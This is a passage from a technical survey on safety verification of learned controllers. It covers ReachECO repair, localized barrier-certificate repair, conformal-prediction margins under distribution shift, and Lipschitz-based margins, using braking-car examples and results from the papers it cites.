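When the mistake comes long before the violation, a repair method has to work backwards from the failure. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents such a method, called ReachECO. It works on controllers that divide the state space into a finite grid of cells and take one fixed action in each. These controllers are networks built from small lookup tables, which engineers can train by the usual gradient methods but which are also exactly digital circuits. The verifier can read off the action for each cell instead of bounding a network's output.

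The procedure runs as follows:

1. Starting from boxes that cover the initial states, compute boxes that contain every state the loop can reach at the next step and in between.
2. Flag a box as failing if the motion from it may touch the unsafe set, or may end in the *losing set*, which contains states from which no available action can prevent a later violation. At first the losing set may contain only the unsafe states.
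3. For each failing box, search for another action that is safe for one step.
4. If there is none, go back to the box before it and search for actions that are safe for two steps, then three, and so on. For every box that an action might lead to, the search must find a safe next action. Boxes with no way out join the losing set, which shortens later searches.
5. Record all the safe continuations found for each failure as a constraint. A solver then picks one action per cell so that all constraints hold and the controller stays close to the original. If two constraints demand different actions in one cell, move the conflicting ones back another step.
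6. Restart the forward computation from the earliest step that the changes affect.

The run succeeds if it reaches a chosen number of steps without a failure, or if the boxes at some step all lie within the boxes from the previous step. In the second case, the loop is safe for all time. If the search gets back to the initial states without finding a solution, it returns "unknown".

A toy braking problem illustrates the backtracking. At each step the car either coasts or lowers its speed by 1, then moves forward by its speed, and it crashes if the gap reaches zero. The controller brakes when the gap is 3 or less. From a gap of 7 and a speed of 3, the car coasts to a gap of 4 and then to a gap of 1, where it brakes to speed 2 and crashes. Coasting would also crash, so gap 1 at speed 3 joins the losing set. One step earlier, at gap 4 and speed 3, the car can still avoid a crash by braking. This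 takes it to gap 2 at speed 2, and braking again takes it to gap 1 at speed 1, from which it can stop. The original rule already brakes in those later states, so the repair changes only one cell, gap 4 at speed 3. Raising the threshold from 3 to 4 would also work, but slower cars would then brake early too.

The finished repair has the form

π′(x) = π₀(x) + Σ g_q(x) Δ_q,

where g_q is 1 inside cell q and 0 outside, and Δ_q is the correction for that cell. This is a region-by-region shift with very small regions. Because the controller is a digital circuit, the correction is exactly zero outside the repaired cells, whereas REASSURE only approximates this.

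#### What the theorems guarantee

Kresse and colleagues prove that ReachECO is sound, meaning that any controller it returns is safe for the stated number of steps or for all time, provided that the boxes contain every possible motion.

They also prove that the repair procedure terminates. Each successful repair adds a constraint that the failing controller violates, and this can happen only finitely many times because there are finitely many cells and actions. But the number of possible controllers is so large that the theorem gives no useful limit on running time. Boetius and colleagues showed that counterexample-guided retraining is not guaranteed to terminate in general.

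ReachECO's completeness theorem guarantees that it finds a safe controller if some controller on the same grid would pass the verifier's check, the search tries every action, and the solver never runs out of time. A controller that is safe but fails the check because the boxes are too loose does not meet the first condition. In the experiments the search tried only selected actions, so the theorem applies there only if these include the actions of a controller that would pass.

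#### Results

The first test used the cruise-control problem of Teuber and colleagues. Five trained controllers collided in 12% to 33% of simulated runs. ReachECO repaired all five and proved them safe for unlimited time. For gaps up to 30 metres, verification and repair took an average of 163 seconds when the program did not learn a losing set, 29 seconds when it did, and 3 seconds when it had the exact set from the start. For gaps up to 100 metres, a search that tried only full braking and did not start with the exact set took 19 seconds and changed the output in about 13% of states.

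The second was the spacecraft-docking problem from ARCH-COMP. No tool in the 2025 competition certified the problem's full starting region. ReachECO certified three new lookup-table controllers from a larger region, over more than 850 steps, in 15 to 65 minutes each, but the competition's own network remains unproved. One controller needed no changes. Another needed changes in five cells, although it had never failed in simulation from the starting region. The third failed in 24% of simulated runs, and its repair changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total.

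In the third test, Car2D, a car steers around two obstacles, so no single direction of correction is safe, and the repair could adjust the steering either way. The original controller was safe in all 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier found a possible collision at the third step. ReachECO fixed this in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells. Simulated runs almost never visit some of those cells, and Kresse and colleagues cannot determine whether the changes there prevent rare collisions or only compensate for loose boxes.

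All three systems have at most four state variables. Searches many steps deep require a lot of computation, and the programs that bound the plant's motion are specific to each problem.

### Repairing a certificate around a new obstacle

A safety proof can also fail because the surroundings have changed. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, start with a controller that already has a proof and then add an obstacle. The proof rests on a certificate, a neural network B that is zero or negative at every starting state and positive at every unsafe one. For some constant λ between 0 and 1, it also satisfies

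B(next state) ≤ λB(x)

at every state x that is not unsafe. B therefore never becomes positive along a run, and the system never reaches an unsafe state.

A new obstacle usually lies where B is negative. Adding a constant to B could make it positive there, but might make it positive at a starting state too. The constant also makes the inequality harder to satisfy whenever λ is below 1. Lv and colleagues therefore change B only in a box around the obstacle.

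Inside the box they reuse most of an existing certificate. All layers except the last turn a state into a list of numbers φ(x), and the last layer takes a weighted sum w·φ(x). They map the box onto a region that already has a certificate, keep φ, and treat only the weights w as unknown. For a fixed controller, every condition is then linear in w:

- w·φ is at most zero wherever the system can enter the box;
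- w·φ is at least a small positive number on the obstacle;
- w·(φ(next state) − λ′φ(x)) is at most zero in the rest of the box, where λ′ plays the part of λ.

There are infinitely many states, so the method imposes the conditions on a grid, with an extra margin for how much the functions can change between grid points. A linear program, which can be solved quickly, then finds the weights that minimise the total violation. If the minimum is zero, the new certificate is valid in the box.

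This step cannot work for a controller that drives into the obstacle, because no certificate exists for it. If the violation stays above zero, a second stage also adjusts the controller inside the box, using the remaining violation as the training loss. If that fails too, a third stage retrains both networks only for the box.

The theorem also requires the inequality to hold across every crossing between the old and new certificates' regions, in both directions, after multiplying the new certificate by a suitable positive constant. This is stricter than necessary for safety, since it would be enough for the certificate's value to be zero or negative after each crossing.

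Lv and colleagues added five obstacles, one after another, to each of four small systems and restored the proof every time. The first obstacle was the hardest. For a pendulum, the first repair took 932 seconds and needed the third stage, while later ones took about 85 seconds each. Later repairs could start from a controller and certificate already repaired for an obstacle, and most needed only the linear program.

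Retraining everything from scratch succeeded for the first obstacle on three systems and then reached its two-hour limit. The reported average speed-up of 17.3 is therefore based on three cases, with speed-ups ranging from about 3.5 to 26. After five obstacles, the repaired controllers' average reward was 16.2% below the original controller's.

On the pendulum and on a car that has to climb a hill, the first two stages failed with a box at 60% of the default size because it left too little room. A box at 140% needed local retraining. The method also changes only the certificate's last layer, which may not be flexible enough for more complicated systems.

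### What retraining can break

Retraining the controller is an alternative to these methods, and it can handle two-sided limits and early mistakes. But a change that fixes the controller's behavior in one state can make it worse in another.

Guan and Li compared their local method with full retraining on 1,708 simulated driving scenarios. The local method leaves the original network frozen and adds a learned correction only in states that look unsafe but recoverable. Full retraining updated all the network's weights by reinforcement learning on the same unsafe scenarios. Lu and colleagues compared two random searches over a controller's weights. One was designed only to fix failures, while the other also rejected any change that caused a failure at a sampled state in an already verified region.

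| System | Method | Failures repaired | Good cases lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Local correction | 117 of 244 | 13 of 1,464 |
| Driving | Retraining | 111 of 244 | 593 of 1,464 |
| Underwater vehicle | Weight search | 730 of 896 | 9 of 141 |
| Underwater vehicle | Weight search with protection | 730 of 896 | 0 of 141 |
| Car on a hill | Weight search | 189 of 523 | 29 of 366 |
| Car on a hill | Weight search with protection | 123 of 523 | 0 of 366 |

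In the driving test, retraining raised the number of unsafe scenarios from 244 to 726, while the local correction lowered it to 140. The comparison is somewhat unfair to retraining, which used only scenarios where the original network had failed. Adding safe scenarios to the training data might have preserved more of the network's safe behavior. The local correction is not proved safe either. In theory it acts only where the original network is unsafe, but neural networks estimate where that is, and 13 scenarios that had been safe became unsafe.

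The other rows count regions of starting states. A region is "lost" if it no longer passes verification, though it may not contain a failure. A region is "repaired" if 100 sampled starts all succeed, though other starts in it may still fail. For the underwater vehicle, the protected search ended with 173 verified regions out of 2,000, up from 141. On the hill, protection reduced the number of repaired regions by 66.

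Kresse and colleagues found the same side effects in cruise control. Retraining their lookup-table controllers on the failures the verifier found led to a proof but changed the output in 97% of states, compared with 8% for ReachECO given the same information. A REASSURE patch on an ordinary network changed the output in only 1.2% of states. However, that network was already safer before the patch, and the patched version has no proof because the verifier N³V could not handle it.

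*SafeAdapt* (2026) tries to make retraining safe. It computes a region of weight values for which the safety constraints provably hold on the states in a set of demonstrations, then moves the weights back into that region after every training update. In two small grid worlds, controllers trained this way stayed safe on the original task while learning a new one, whereas controllers trained with only a penalty for drifting from the old behaviour lost that safety.

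## How does a conformal margin differ from a verified one?

A verified margin requires equations for the plant and a verifier that can handle the network. An engineer who lacks either can still measure the predictor's past errors. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns these errors into a margin that is large enough for the next case with a chosen probability. For the braking predictor, such a margin can come within 22 centimetres of the verified 3.75 metres, but it stops being reliable when the car's speeds start to differ from those at which the errors were measured.

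### From past errors to a margin

Suppose the engineer makes 99 test stops at random speeds, separate from any used in training. Each time, the engineer records the prediction's shortfall. To get a margin that is sufficient with probability 1 − α from n such calibration errors, the engineer then:

1. sorts the errors from smallest to largest;
2. computes the rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up;
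3. takes the k-th smallest error as the margin.

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, k is 90, so the margin is the 90th smallest of the 99 errors.

This method is split conformal prediction, where "split" means that the calibration data are kept separate from the training data. It relies on the ranks of the errors. Adding the next stop's error to the list makes 100 errors. If nothing distinguishes the next stop from the test stops, its error is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. The error stays within the margin exactly when it is among the 90 smallest, which has probability 90/100.

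The condition that nothing distinguishes the next stop is called exchangeability. It means that the old and new errors together would have the same joint distribution in any other order. Independent draws from one fixed distribution satisfy it. The argument needs no assumption about the shape of that distribution, the design of the network or the quality of its predictions, although a poor predictor gets a large margin. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* that the probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) if the errors vary continuously, so the method gives little more protection than the engineer asked for.

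The same argument applies to Ducoffe's networks for aircraft braking distance, whose shift equals the largest underestimate among 181,000 examples. If new landings resemble the sample, the probability that the next underestimate exceeds that shift is at most 1 in 181,001.

### The luck of one calibration set

The 90% is an average over two random draws, the calibration set and the new case. An engineer has only one calibration set, and the margin computed from it may cover more or less than 90% of future cases. *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (Hsu and Tsukamoto, 2025) gives the distribution of this coverage as Beta(k, n + 1 − k). For 99 errors and a 90% target, it is Beta(90, 10), which has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of about 0.03.

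About 46% of calibration sets of this size therefore give a margin that covers less than 90% of new cases, and about 6% give one that covers less than 85%. The engineer cannot tell from the errors alone whether this has happened. More data narrow the spread, and with 9,999 errors the standard deviation of the coverage is 0.003.

Another option is to choose a higher rank, so that coverage reaches the target with a stated confidence. One such rule subtracts √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) from α before computing the rank, where δ is the accepted chance that the calibration set leaves coverage below the target. For 200 errors, a 90% target and δ = 0.05, this rule gives the 198th smallest error, while the basic formula gives the 181st.

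### Two kinds of traffic

Suppose the car approaches obstacles at speeds spread evenly from 0 to 30 m/s. The shortfall exceeds a margin m only in a band of speeds around 15 m/s, whose width is 18 − 2√(36 + 12m) according to the formulas for the braking predictor. For a 90% margin, the band can take up a tenth of the range, or 3 m/s, which gives m = 1.69 metres. For a 99% margin, it can be 0.3 m/s wide, which gives 3.53 metres. A very large calibration set would produce these values, but with only 99 test stops, a margin meant to cover 90% could easily be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.7 metres.

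Now suppose the car moves to city streets where it makes every approach at 14 to 16 m/s (about 50 to 58 km/h). These speeds are within the original range, but the shortfall is now at least 2.33 metres. The 1.69-metre margin is therefore too small on every approach, and the car hits the obstacle at 2.8 to 5 m/s.

| Margin | Size (m) | Collisions, speeds 0 to 30 m/s | Collisions, speeds 14 to 16 m/s |
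|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, 90% | 1.69 | 10% | 100% |
| Conformal, 95% | 2.67 | 5% | 75% |
| Conformal, 99% | 3.53 | 1% | 15% |
| Verified | 3.75 | 0 | 0 |

The verified margin covers the worst speed in the range, however often that speed occurs. A conformal margin can leave the worst speeds uncovered as long as they are rare. The predictor and the car are the same in both columns, and an engineer who checks only that new speeds stay within the calibrated range would notice nothing wrong.

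In this example, the 99% margin is only 22 centimetres smaller than the verified one, so the engineer gains very little by accepting the extra risk. The saving would be larger for a predictor with rare but very large errors, because a verified margin has to cover them.

### A guarantee for a whole run

So far, each approach to an obstacle has produced one error. A controller that uses a prediction at every step can fail at any one of them. The errors within one run are also not exchangeable because a smeared camera lens, for example, affects many consecutive images.

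One solution is to calibrate each step separately and add up the chances of failure, which is called a union bound. For 95% reliability over 100 steps, each step may fail with a probability of at most 0.0005. The rank k must not exceed n, and Hsu and Tsukamoto give the minimum as n ≥ (1 − α)/α. With α = 0.0005, the engineer needs at least 1,999 calibration runs, and with exactly 1,999 the margin at each step is the largest error seen at that step. The union bound overestimates the chance of failure when errors occur together. For example, it can count a single run with a smeared lens up to 100 times.

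The alternative is to give each run a single score, its largest error at any step. Whole runs are exchangeable even though the steps within them are not, so the rank formula applies to the scores directly. The minimum for 95% coverage falls to 19 runs. But using only 19 runs gives weak protection, because the margin is then the largest of the 19 scores, and about one such margin in seven covers less than 90% of new runs.

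A single score per run also gives every step the same margin, even if errors are large only near the end. More refined methods weight the steps before taking the maximum. They need extra runs to choose the weights, because weights chosen on the calibration runs would fit those runs better than new ones.

### When the margin changes the data

Hsu and Tsukamoto use a conformal margin inside the controller itself. They learn a model of the plant from data and score each calibration run by the largest difference between the motion the model predicts and the true motion. The conformal bound on this score is q. The controller relies on a barrier function h, which is zero or positive on the safe states. At each state x it must choose an action for which

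(rate of change of h according to the model) + γh(x) ≥ q · (slope of h at x),

where γ is a positive constant. A model error of at most q can lower the true rate by at most q times the slope. The true rate is therefore at least −γh(x), so h can shrink towards zero but never become negative. For tasks that require the system to settle at a target, a similar condition makes a Lyapunov function fall.

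They tested the method on four simulated systems, each time against the same kind of controller without the margin.

| System | Length of run (s) | Target probability | Bound q | Result without the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 5 | 90% | 0.196 | did not settle at the required rate |
| Cruise control | 5 | 95% | 0.102 | broke the safe-distance rule |
| Steered car | 10 | 90% | 0.554 | hit the obstacle |
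| Cart with pole | 5 | 95% | 0.144 | did not settle at the required rate |

With the margin, the simulated runs met the requirement in all four cases. For the last two systems, the barrier and Lyapunov functions are neural networks trained at sampled states, so the inequality may fail at other states. Hsu and Tsukamoto show how to bound such violations with a second round of conformal prediction, but they note that the result then guarantees safety only if the violations are small enough.

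Another difficulty is that the calibration data come from runs under one controller, and the bound q then defines a new one. The new controller visits different states and takes different actions, so the model's errors may also differ. Hsu and Tsukamoto assume that the old and new scores are exchangeable. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when they are not.

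In their example, a point x starts between 0 and 1 on a line and must stay at or above 0. In the learned model, its velocity equals the control u, but the true velocity is −(1 + x)u, so the model has the direction wrong. The calibration controller always outputs −0.3, which moves the point away from 0 and keeps every run safe. Over two-second runs, the 90% bound on the model's error is 1.34. With γ = 0.5, the new controller must therefore choose u ≥ 1.34 − 0.5x, which is at least 0.84 for every starting point. This would move the point away from 0 if the model were right, but it actually moves the point towards 0, and every run becomes unsafe within about 0.63 seconds.

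The bound of 1.34 held for 90% of runs under the old controller but holds for none under the new one. A larger margin would make this worse, because the controller would push harder in the wrong direction. The model is deliberately bad, but the example disproves the general claim that adding a conformal margin to a safe controller keeps it safe.

Collecting new data under the new controller does not solve the problem by itself, because the new data give a new bound, which in turn leads to a third controller.

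#### Updating the margin in small steps

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues break the circle by limiting how far each update can move the errors. Let r be the current margin and q the conformal bound from fresh runs under the current controller. Suppose that changing the margin by some amount changes the worst error of any run by at most κ times that amount. The new margin r′ is then large enough if

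r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|.

For example, let r = 2, q = 1.5 and κ = 0.3. Lowering the margin straight to 1.5 would leave no allowance for the change in behaviour. The smallest value that satisfies the inequality is 1.62, since 1.5 + 0.3 · 0.38 is also about 1.62. If q were 2.5 instead, the margin would have to rise to 2.71.

The resulting guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration runs, a new run under the updated controller stays safe with probability at least 1 − α. If κ is below 1/3, the margins also settle near the value at which the margin equals the error bound, apart from sampling error.

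However, κ depends on how sharply the true plant's motion can change with the state and the action, so the method needs the kind of worst-case knowledge that conformal prediction was supposed to make unnecessary. κ also grows exponentially with the length of the run. An engineer can estimate part of it from data, but the guarantee then loses some confidence.

The main test was a simulated maze with 17 round obstacles. Each of 20 rounds used 200 calibration runs and 500 test runs, with κ set to 0.3 and a target coverage of 90%. A bound calibrated once and never updated covered the model's error in 66.8% of runs. Recalibrating every round without allowing for the change in controller raised this to 87.2%, and the full method reached 99.8%. The full method's margin fell from 2.75 to about 2.38 within two rounds. Its coverage exceeded 90% partly because the stricter rank rule uses the 198th of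 200 scores.

The method restored the statistical claim, but the test does not show that the method prevents collisions, because all three controllers avoided every obstacle in the maze. On an inverted pendulum, the bound calibrated only once also worked well.

#### Allowing for a limited shift

The inequality above uses robust conformal prediction, which enlarges the margin to allow for a limited change between the calibration data and new data. Here the limit is on how much each run's score can change. Other versions limit the distance between the two distributions.

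In the braking example, the second approach works only if the distribution of approaches changes little. The distance between the old and new distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. If this distance is at most 5 percentage points, a margin that covers 95% of the old approaches covers at least 90% of the new ones, so the engineer can use 2.67 metres instead of 1.69. At 10 points, the margin would have to cover all the old approaches, which no finite sample can guarantee. The distance between the two kinds of traffic is 93 points. The engineer also has to know an upper limit on the distance in advance, and data collected before the change do not provide one.

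#### Adjusting after each error

Adaptive conformal inference makes no assumption about the data at all. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, use it in a monitor that raises an alarm when a car's predicted path leads to a collision. After each prediction, the method changes the failure rate that it uses to choose the next margin:

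α_next = α_now + γ(α − e).

α is the target failure rate, e is 1 if the last margin was too small and 0 if it was sufficient, and γ is now a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each failure lowers the working rate by 0.009, which enlarges the margin, and each success raises the rate by 0.001.

Over T predictions, the actual share of failures differs from α by at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(Tγ), where α₁ is the starting value. For the settings above, the bound is 91/T, or about 9 percentage points after 1,000 predictions and 0.9 after 10,000. It holds for any sequence of data, even one an adversary chose.

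However, it applies only to long-run averages, and the method enlarges the margin only after a failure. Suppose the braking car used the method to set its shift, starting from the 90% margin, and then moved to the city streets. The margin would have to grow from 1.69 to at least 2.33 metres before any approach could succeed, so at least the first four would end in collisions. The method is much better suited to alarms than to braking, because a failure in a monitor is a wrong forecast, which the system may survive. Lin and colleagues combine it with predictors updated as conditions change, because the adaptive margins alone would cause too many false alarms.

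Unfamiliar conditions do not always make a controller fail. A small network trained to balance a pole on a cart handled changes in the pole's mass on average, but did worse as gravity increased. The conformal guarantee stops applying as soon as the data shift, even though the controller may remain safe.

### Why use a conformal margin at all?

A proof about the braking car assumes that its brakes slow it by 6 m/s². If worn brakes manage only 5 m/s², the car needs v²/10 metres to stop, and the verified shift of 3.75 metres is too small above about 12.9 m/s, which is 57% of the speed range. The proof is still correct for a car that brakes at 6 m/s². Measuring stopping distances in tests with the worn brakes, at speeds spread evenly over the range, would give a 90% conformal margin of about 9.9 metres. This margin includes the effects of wear, wet roads and anything else that affected the test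 stops, even if nobody modelled them.

Conformal prediction works equally well for a network of twenty neurons and for one with billions of weights, because the engineer only has to run the predictor, not analyse it. It also works for camera images, and computing the margin takes little more than sorting a list. Lindemann and colleagues base their case for the method on these advantages. They describe statistical verification as an efficient alternative to exhaustive checking, one that covers a fraction 1 − α of a system's behaviours.

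A conformal margin can require many calibration runs. A failure rate of α requires at least (1 − α)/α runs, which is 999 for a rate of one in a thousand and 999,999 for one in a million. A simulator can often supply these runs, but the result then depends on the simulator just as a proof depends on the plant model.

### Passing conformal bounds to a verifier

An engineer can also combine the two approaches, using conformal prediction for a perception network's errors and a sound verifier for the rest of the loop.

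*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) combines conformal prediction with Verisig, a reachability tool. It treats the perception network's estimate as the true value plus an error, and finds bounds that contain the error throughout a run with 95% probability. Verisig then computes the reachable set for every error within those bounds. If the error stays within them, the true state stays within the computed set. Because this step is a proof, it adds no further chance of failure, and the computed sets contain the whole run with at least 95% probability.

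Perception errors often depend on the system's state, so Geng and colleagues keep the bounds tight by dividing the states into regions and giving each its own bound. A region's score is the largest error in a run while the system is in that region. They divide the permitted 5% failure rate among the regions, so this is again a union bound, but over at most seven or nine regions instead of every time step. They choose the boundaries with a genetic algorithm that prioritizes regions the system visits often or early, then calibrate the bounds on separate runs.

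Their first test was Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. A network estimates the car's position from images of 400 by 600 pixels, which the researchers blurred to make the task harder. They used 500 runs to choose the regions, 1,500 to calibrate and 2,000 to test. They compared the results with an earlier method that has a separate bound for each time step. The size in the table is the total width of the reachable sets over 90 steps.

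| Error bounds | Size of reachable sets | Test runs within the bounds | Verification time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 regions | 9.85 | 95.1% | 116 |
| 4 regions | 5.27 | 95.4% | 107 |
| 7 regions | 4.36 | 95.2% | 256 |
| By time step (smallest sets) | 5.51 | 94.2% | 48 |

Using seven regions shrank the reachable sets by a fifth but made verification take five times as long, because the tool must follow separate branches whenever a reachable set overlaps two regions. The 94.2% figure does not refute the earlier method, since the result from a single calibration set can easily fall a little below the target.

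The second test was a model racing car that takes a corner using laser distance measurements. With nine regions, the verifier proved that the car stays at least 20.95 centimetres from the walls, compared with 19.99 for the best time-based bounds. The total area of the reachable sets was almost the same, 2.456 against 2.469 square metres, and both methods took about 200 hours. The car's controller always steers fully left or fully right, which creates far more branches than the regions do, so Geng and colleagues merge similar branches. Limiting the branches to 100 per step cut the proof time to 109 hours without changing the proved distance, while a limit of 25 cut it to 49 hours but reduced the distance to 9 centimetres.

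This design avoids the circular dependence that affects barrier controllers. The conformal bounds are used only in the analysis, so the proof covers the same controller that produced the calibration runs. If the proof fails and the engineer changes the controller, the old bounds no longer apply and the engineer must repeat the calibration.

The 95% still depends on the conditions during calibration. The perception network for Mountain Car learned from sharp images, but both the calibration and the test runs used blurred ones. The test therefore shows that the method works with a network operating outside its training conditions. The test does not cover a change after calibration.

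### Sampling under the name of formal verification

Some papers call a conformal check "formal verification" even when they use no verifier. In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) train a network to steer a car past three obstacles to a target. They first compute sets of states from which some permitted action leads safely to the next set, then train the network to follow these sets. A proof shows that a suitable action exists, but not that the network chooses it.

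To check the network, they simulated 1,000 runs for each of three starting regions. A run scores zero if it stays within a chain of safe boxes and reaches the target, and more than zero otherwise. Every run scored zero. For 99.9% confidence the rank is ⌈0.999 · 1,001⌉ = 1,000, so the conformal bound is the largest of the 1,000 scores, which is zero. They conclude that a future run meets the specification with 99.9% confidence, and describe this as formal verification. In a remark, they acknowledge that the network has no formal guarantee of safe tracking. They explain that reachability tools do not scale to many state variables or long runs, though the car in their example has three state variables.

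The calculation is correct, but it leaves open several questions that a reachable-set proof would settle. The car could still crash every time from some starting states, as long as those states make up a small enough share of the starting region. The simulated disturbances were also random and independent at each step, so they rarely pushed the car in the same direction for long. A verifier would have to consider the most harmful sequence of disturbances. At a failure rate of 0.1% per run, a fleet that makes 1,000 runs a day would average one failure a day.

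The 99.9% is again an average over possible test sets. A controller that fails once in every 500 runs on average would still have about a one-in-seven chance of completing 1,000 simulated runs without a failure.

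## What do margins from Lipschitz bounds and tightened constraints guarantee?

A test measures a predictor's shortfall at a single input. To draw conclusions about the inputs between tests, an engineer needs a limit on how fast the shortfall can change. A Lipschitz constant L is such a limit: the shortfalls at two inputs a distance d apart differ by at most L·d. If no input in the range is farther than R from a tested one, a sufficient shift is

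b = (largest shortfall in the tests) + L·R.

In the braking example, the shortfall changes fastest near 15 m/s, where its slope jumps from 1.5 to −1.5 metres per m/s, so L is 1.5. Suppose the engineer tests speeds from 0 to 30 m/s in steps of 2 m/s. The largest shortfall in the 16 tests is 2.33 metres, at 14 and 16 m/s, and every speed in the range is within 1 m/s of a tested one. The margin is therefore 2.33 + 1.5 × 1 = 3.83 metres, only 8 centimetres above the exact 3.75. Unlike a conformal margin, it covers every speed in the range, including rare ones.

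### Where L comes from

The margin is safe only if L is large enough. An engineer without the formulas might estimate L as the steepest slope between neighbouring tests. Here that slope is 1.17, between 12 and 14 m/s, which gives a margin of 3.5 metres. With that margin, a car travelling at 15 m/s would hit the obstacle at 1.7 m/s. Any error in this estimate is on the unsafe side, because the slope between two points can never exceed the true L.

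A Lipschitz bound derived from the formulas is never below the true constant, but it may be well above it. The required distance changes by at most 5 metres per m/s and the prediction by at most 4. Adding the two gives L = 9, which results in a margin of 11.33 metres. For a neural network, the simplest sound bound is found by taking the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a change in its input and multiplying these factors. The product is usually far above the true constant, but bound propagation can tighten it.

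In *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026) accept a value of L only if it comes from a sound computation, even if it isn't tight. Under their bound, if the inputs move by a distance ρ on average, the average loss rises by at most ρL, provided that the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same. This limits how much a change in traffic can raise the average shortfall, but not how much it can raise the shortfall on the worst approach.

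### More inputs, many more tests

For six inputs, a grid with 16 tests per input has about 17 million tests. That grid is still coarser than the one for speed alone, because the centre of a six-dimensional cell is √6, or about 2.4, times as far from the nearest test as the midpoint between two speed tests is. If all inputs are on the same scale, keeping R at 1 takes 38 tests per input, or about 3 billion in total.

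Camera images have thousands of inputs, too many to cover with a grid of pixel values. *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2022) instead treats the perception error as a function of the situation in which the camera took the image. Each image from the paper's simulated car contains 9,216 numbers, but its content depends on only eight variables, which describe the car's position and heading and the placement of five obstacles. A network estimates position and heading from the image. The planner bounds the network's error by adding L·R to the largest training error near the planned path.

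The training set had 250,000 images, which would give fewer than five values per variable on a regular grid. The margin is still small because the error changes slowly. With L = 0.024 and R = 0.69, the planner adds only about 0.017 to the training error.

The theorem behind this bound needs a small correction. It defines R as the radius of the largest ball that contains no sample and fits inside the permitted region. Near an edge, an input can be farther than R from every sample. On a line from 0 to 1 with one sample at 1, the largest such ball has a radius of 0.5, but the point 0 is 1 unit from the sample. A strict proof has to define R as the greatest distance from any input to its nearest sample.

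Chou and colleagues also estimate L, using sampled slopes and extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that extrapolates from observed maxima to larger ones. The estimate is at least the true L with a chosen probability, but only in the limit of infinitely many samples. If a proof uses three such independent estimates, each correct with probability 95%, all three are correct with probability of about 86%.

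The bound holds only in the region that the data cover. In 150 trials with the car, the planner stayed inside this region and the regions where its controller and state estimator are valid, and the car never left the computed tube around its path. With a version of the planner that ignored these regions, the car left its tube in 90 of 150 trials. In one of these trials, the plan took the car to places absent from the training data, the perception error grew, and the car crashed.

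### Changing the controller's parameters

Engineers can apply the same inequality to a controller's parameters instead of its inputs. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, starts from a controller that somebody has checked on a list of scenarios, each with a start and a target. Let m be the smallest distance to any obstacle at any time in any of them. Let L now limit how far the trajectory moves when the parameters change by one unit. A new controller is safe in those scenarios if its parameters lie less than

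m/L

from the old ones, because every point of every trajectory then moves by less than m.

For example, if the old controller keeps 2 metres clear and L is 40 metres per unit, any parameter change shorter than 0.05 is safe. Checking a proposed update takes one distance calculation and no simulation. But a random change of typical size σ in each of n parameters has a length of about σ√n, so with 10,000 parameters, each could change by only about 0.0005. The guarantee also covers only the listed scenarios.

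Scrivens tested the idea on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, allowing changes only to 147,456 parameters in added layers. The test used perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, in place of clearance. The model scored 16.3 and the limit was twice that, so m was 16.31. Scrivens estimated L as 0.168 from trial changes in 100 random directions, with a fivefold safety factor. All 50 sampled changes within a radius of 2.53 were safe, as were 92 of 100 outside it.

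This is weak evidence for the formula. The paper gives 2.53 as m/L, but 16.31/0.168 is about 97. The 2.53 comes from capping the radius at half the length of the parameter vector. If any of the eight unsafe changes was shorter than 97, the estimated L is too low to guarantee safety within a radius of m/L. For models with up to 17,408 adjustable parameters, Scrivens derives L analytically, so the guarantee does not depend on sampling.

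### One number for a whole trajectory

The clearance m is a special case of a more general margin. Temporal logic expresses requirements about time, such as "always keep the gap" or "eventually reach the target". Its usual semantics gives a verdict of true or false. A quantitative version gives a *robustness value*, calculated as follows:

- A condition such as "gap ≥ 10" has the value gap − 10 at each moment.
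- "Always" takes the smallest value over the time interval, and "eventually" takes the largest.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign.

A trajectory meets the requirement if its robustness value is positive and violates it if the value is negative. The size of the value is a margin. The verdict stays the same if the value of every basic condition changes by less than this margin at every moment, because a minimum or maximum cannot change by more than the largest change in the values it is taken from.

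For the ARCH-COMP cruise-control requirement, the robustness is the smallest value of gap − 10 − 1.4·speed during the five seconds after the lead car brakes. Suppose the robustness is 3 metres in one run. If the gap were 1.5 metres shorter and the speed 1 m/s higher throughout, the robustness would fall by 2.9 metres and the run would still pass.

The robustness value describes a single trajectory. To cover other starting states, an engineer again needs a Lipschitz constant. If moving the start by one unit changes every condition by at most L, a run with robustness ρ proves that all starts within ρ/L are safe. The value also depends on units. If a requirement combines a distance with a speed limit, converting the speed from m/s to km/h can change which condition sets the minimum. A large value doesn't protect against delay either. A car that must be in a parking space at exactly five seconds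 can have a good margin because it passes through the centre of the space at that moment, but fail if it arrives a second late.

### Shrinking the limits for a network that copies an optimiser

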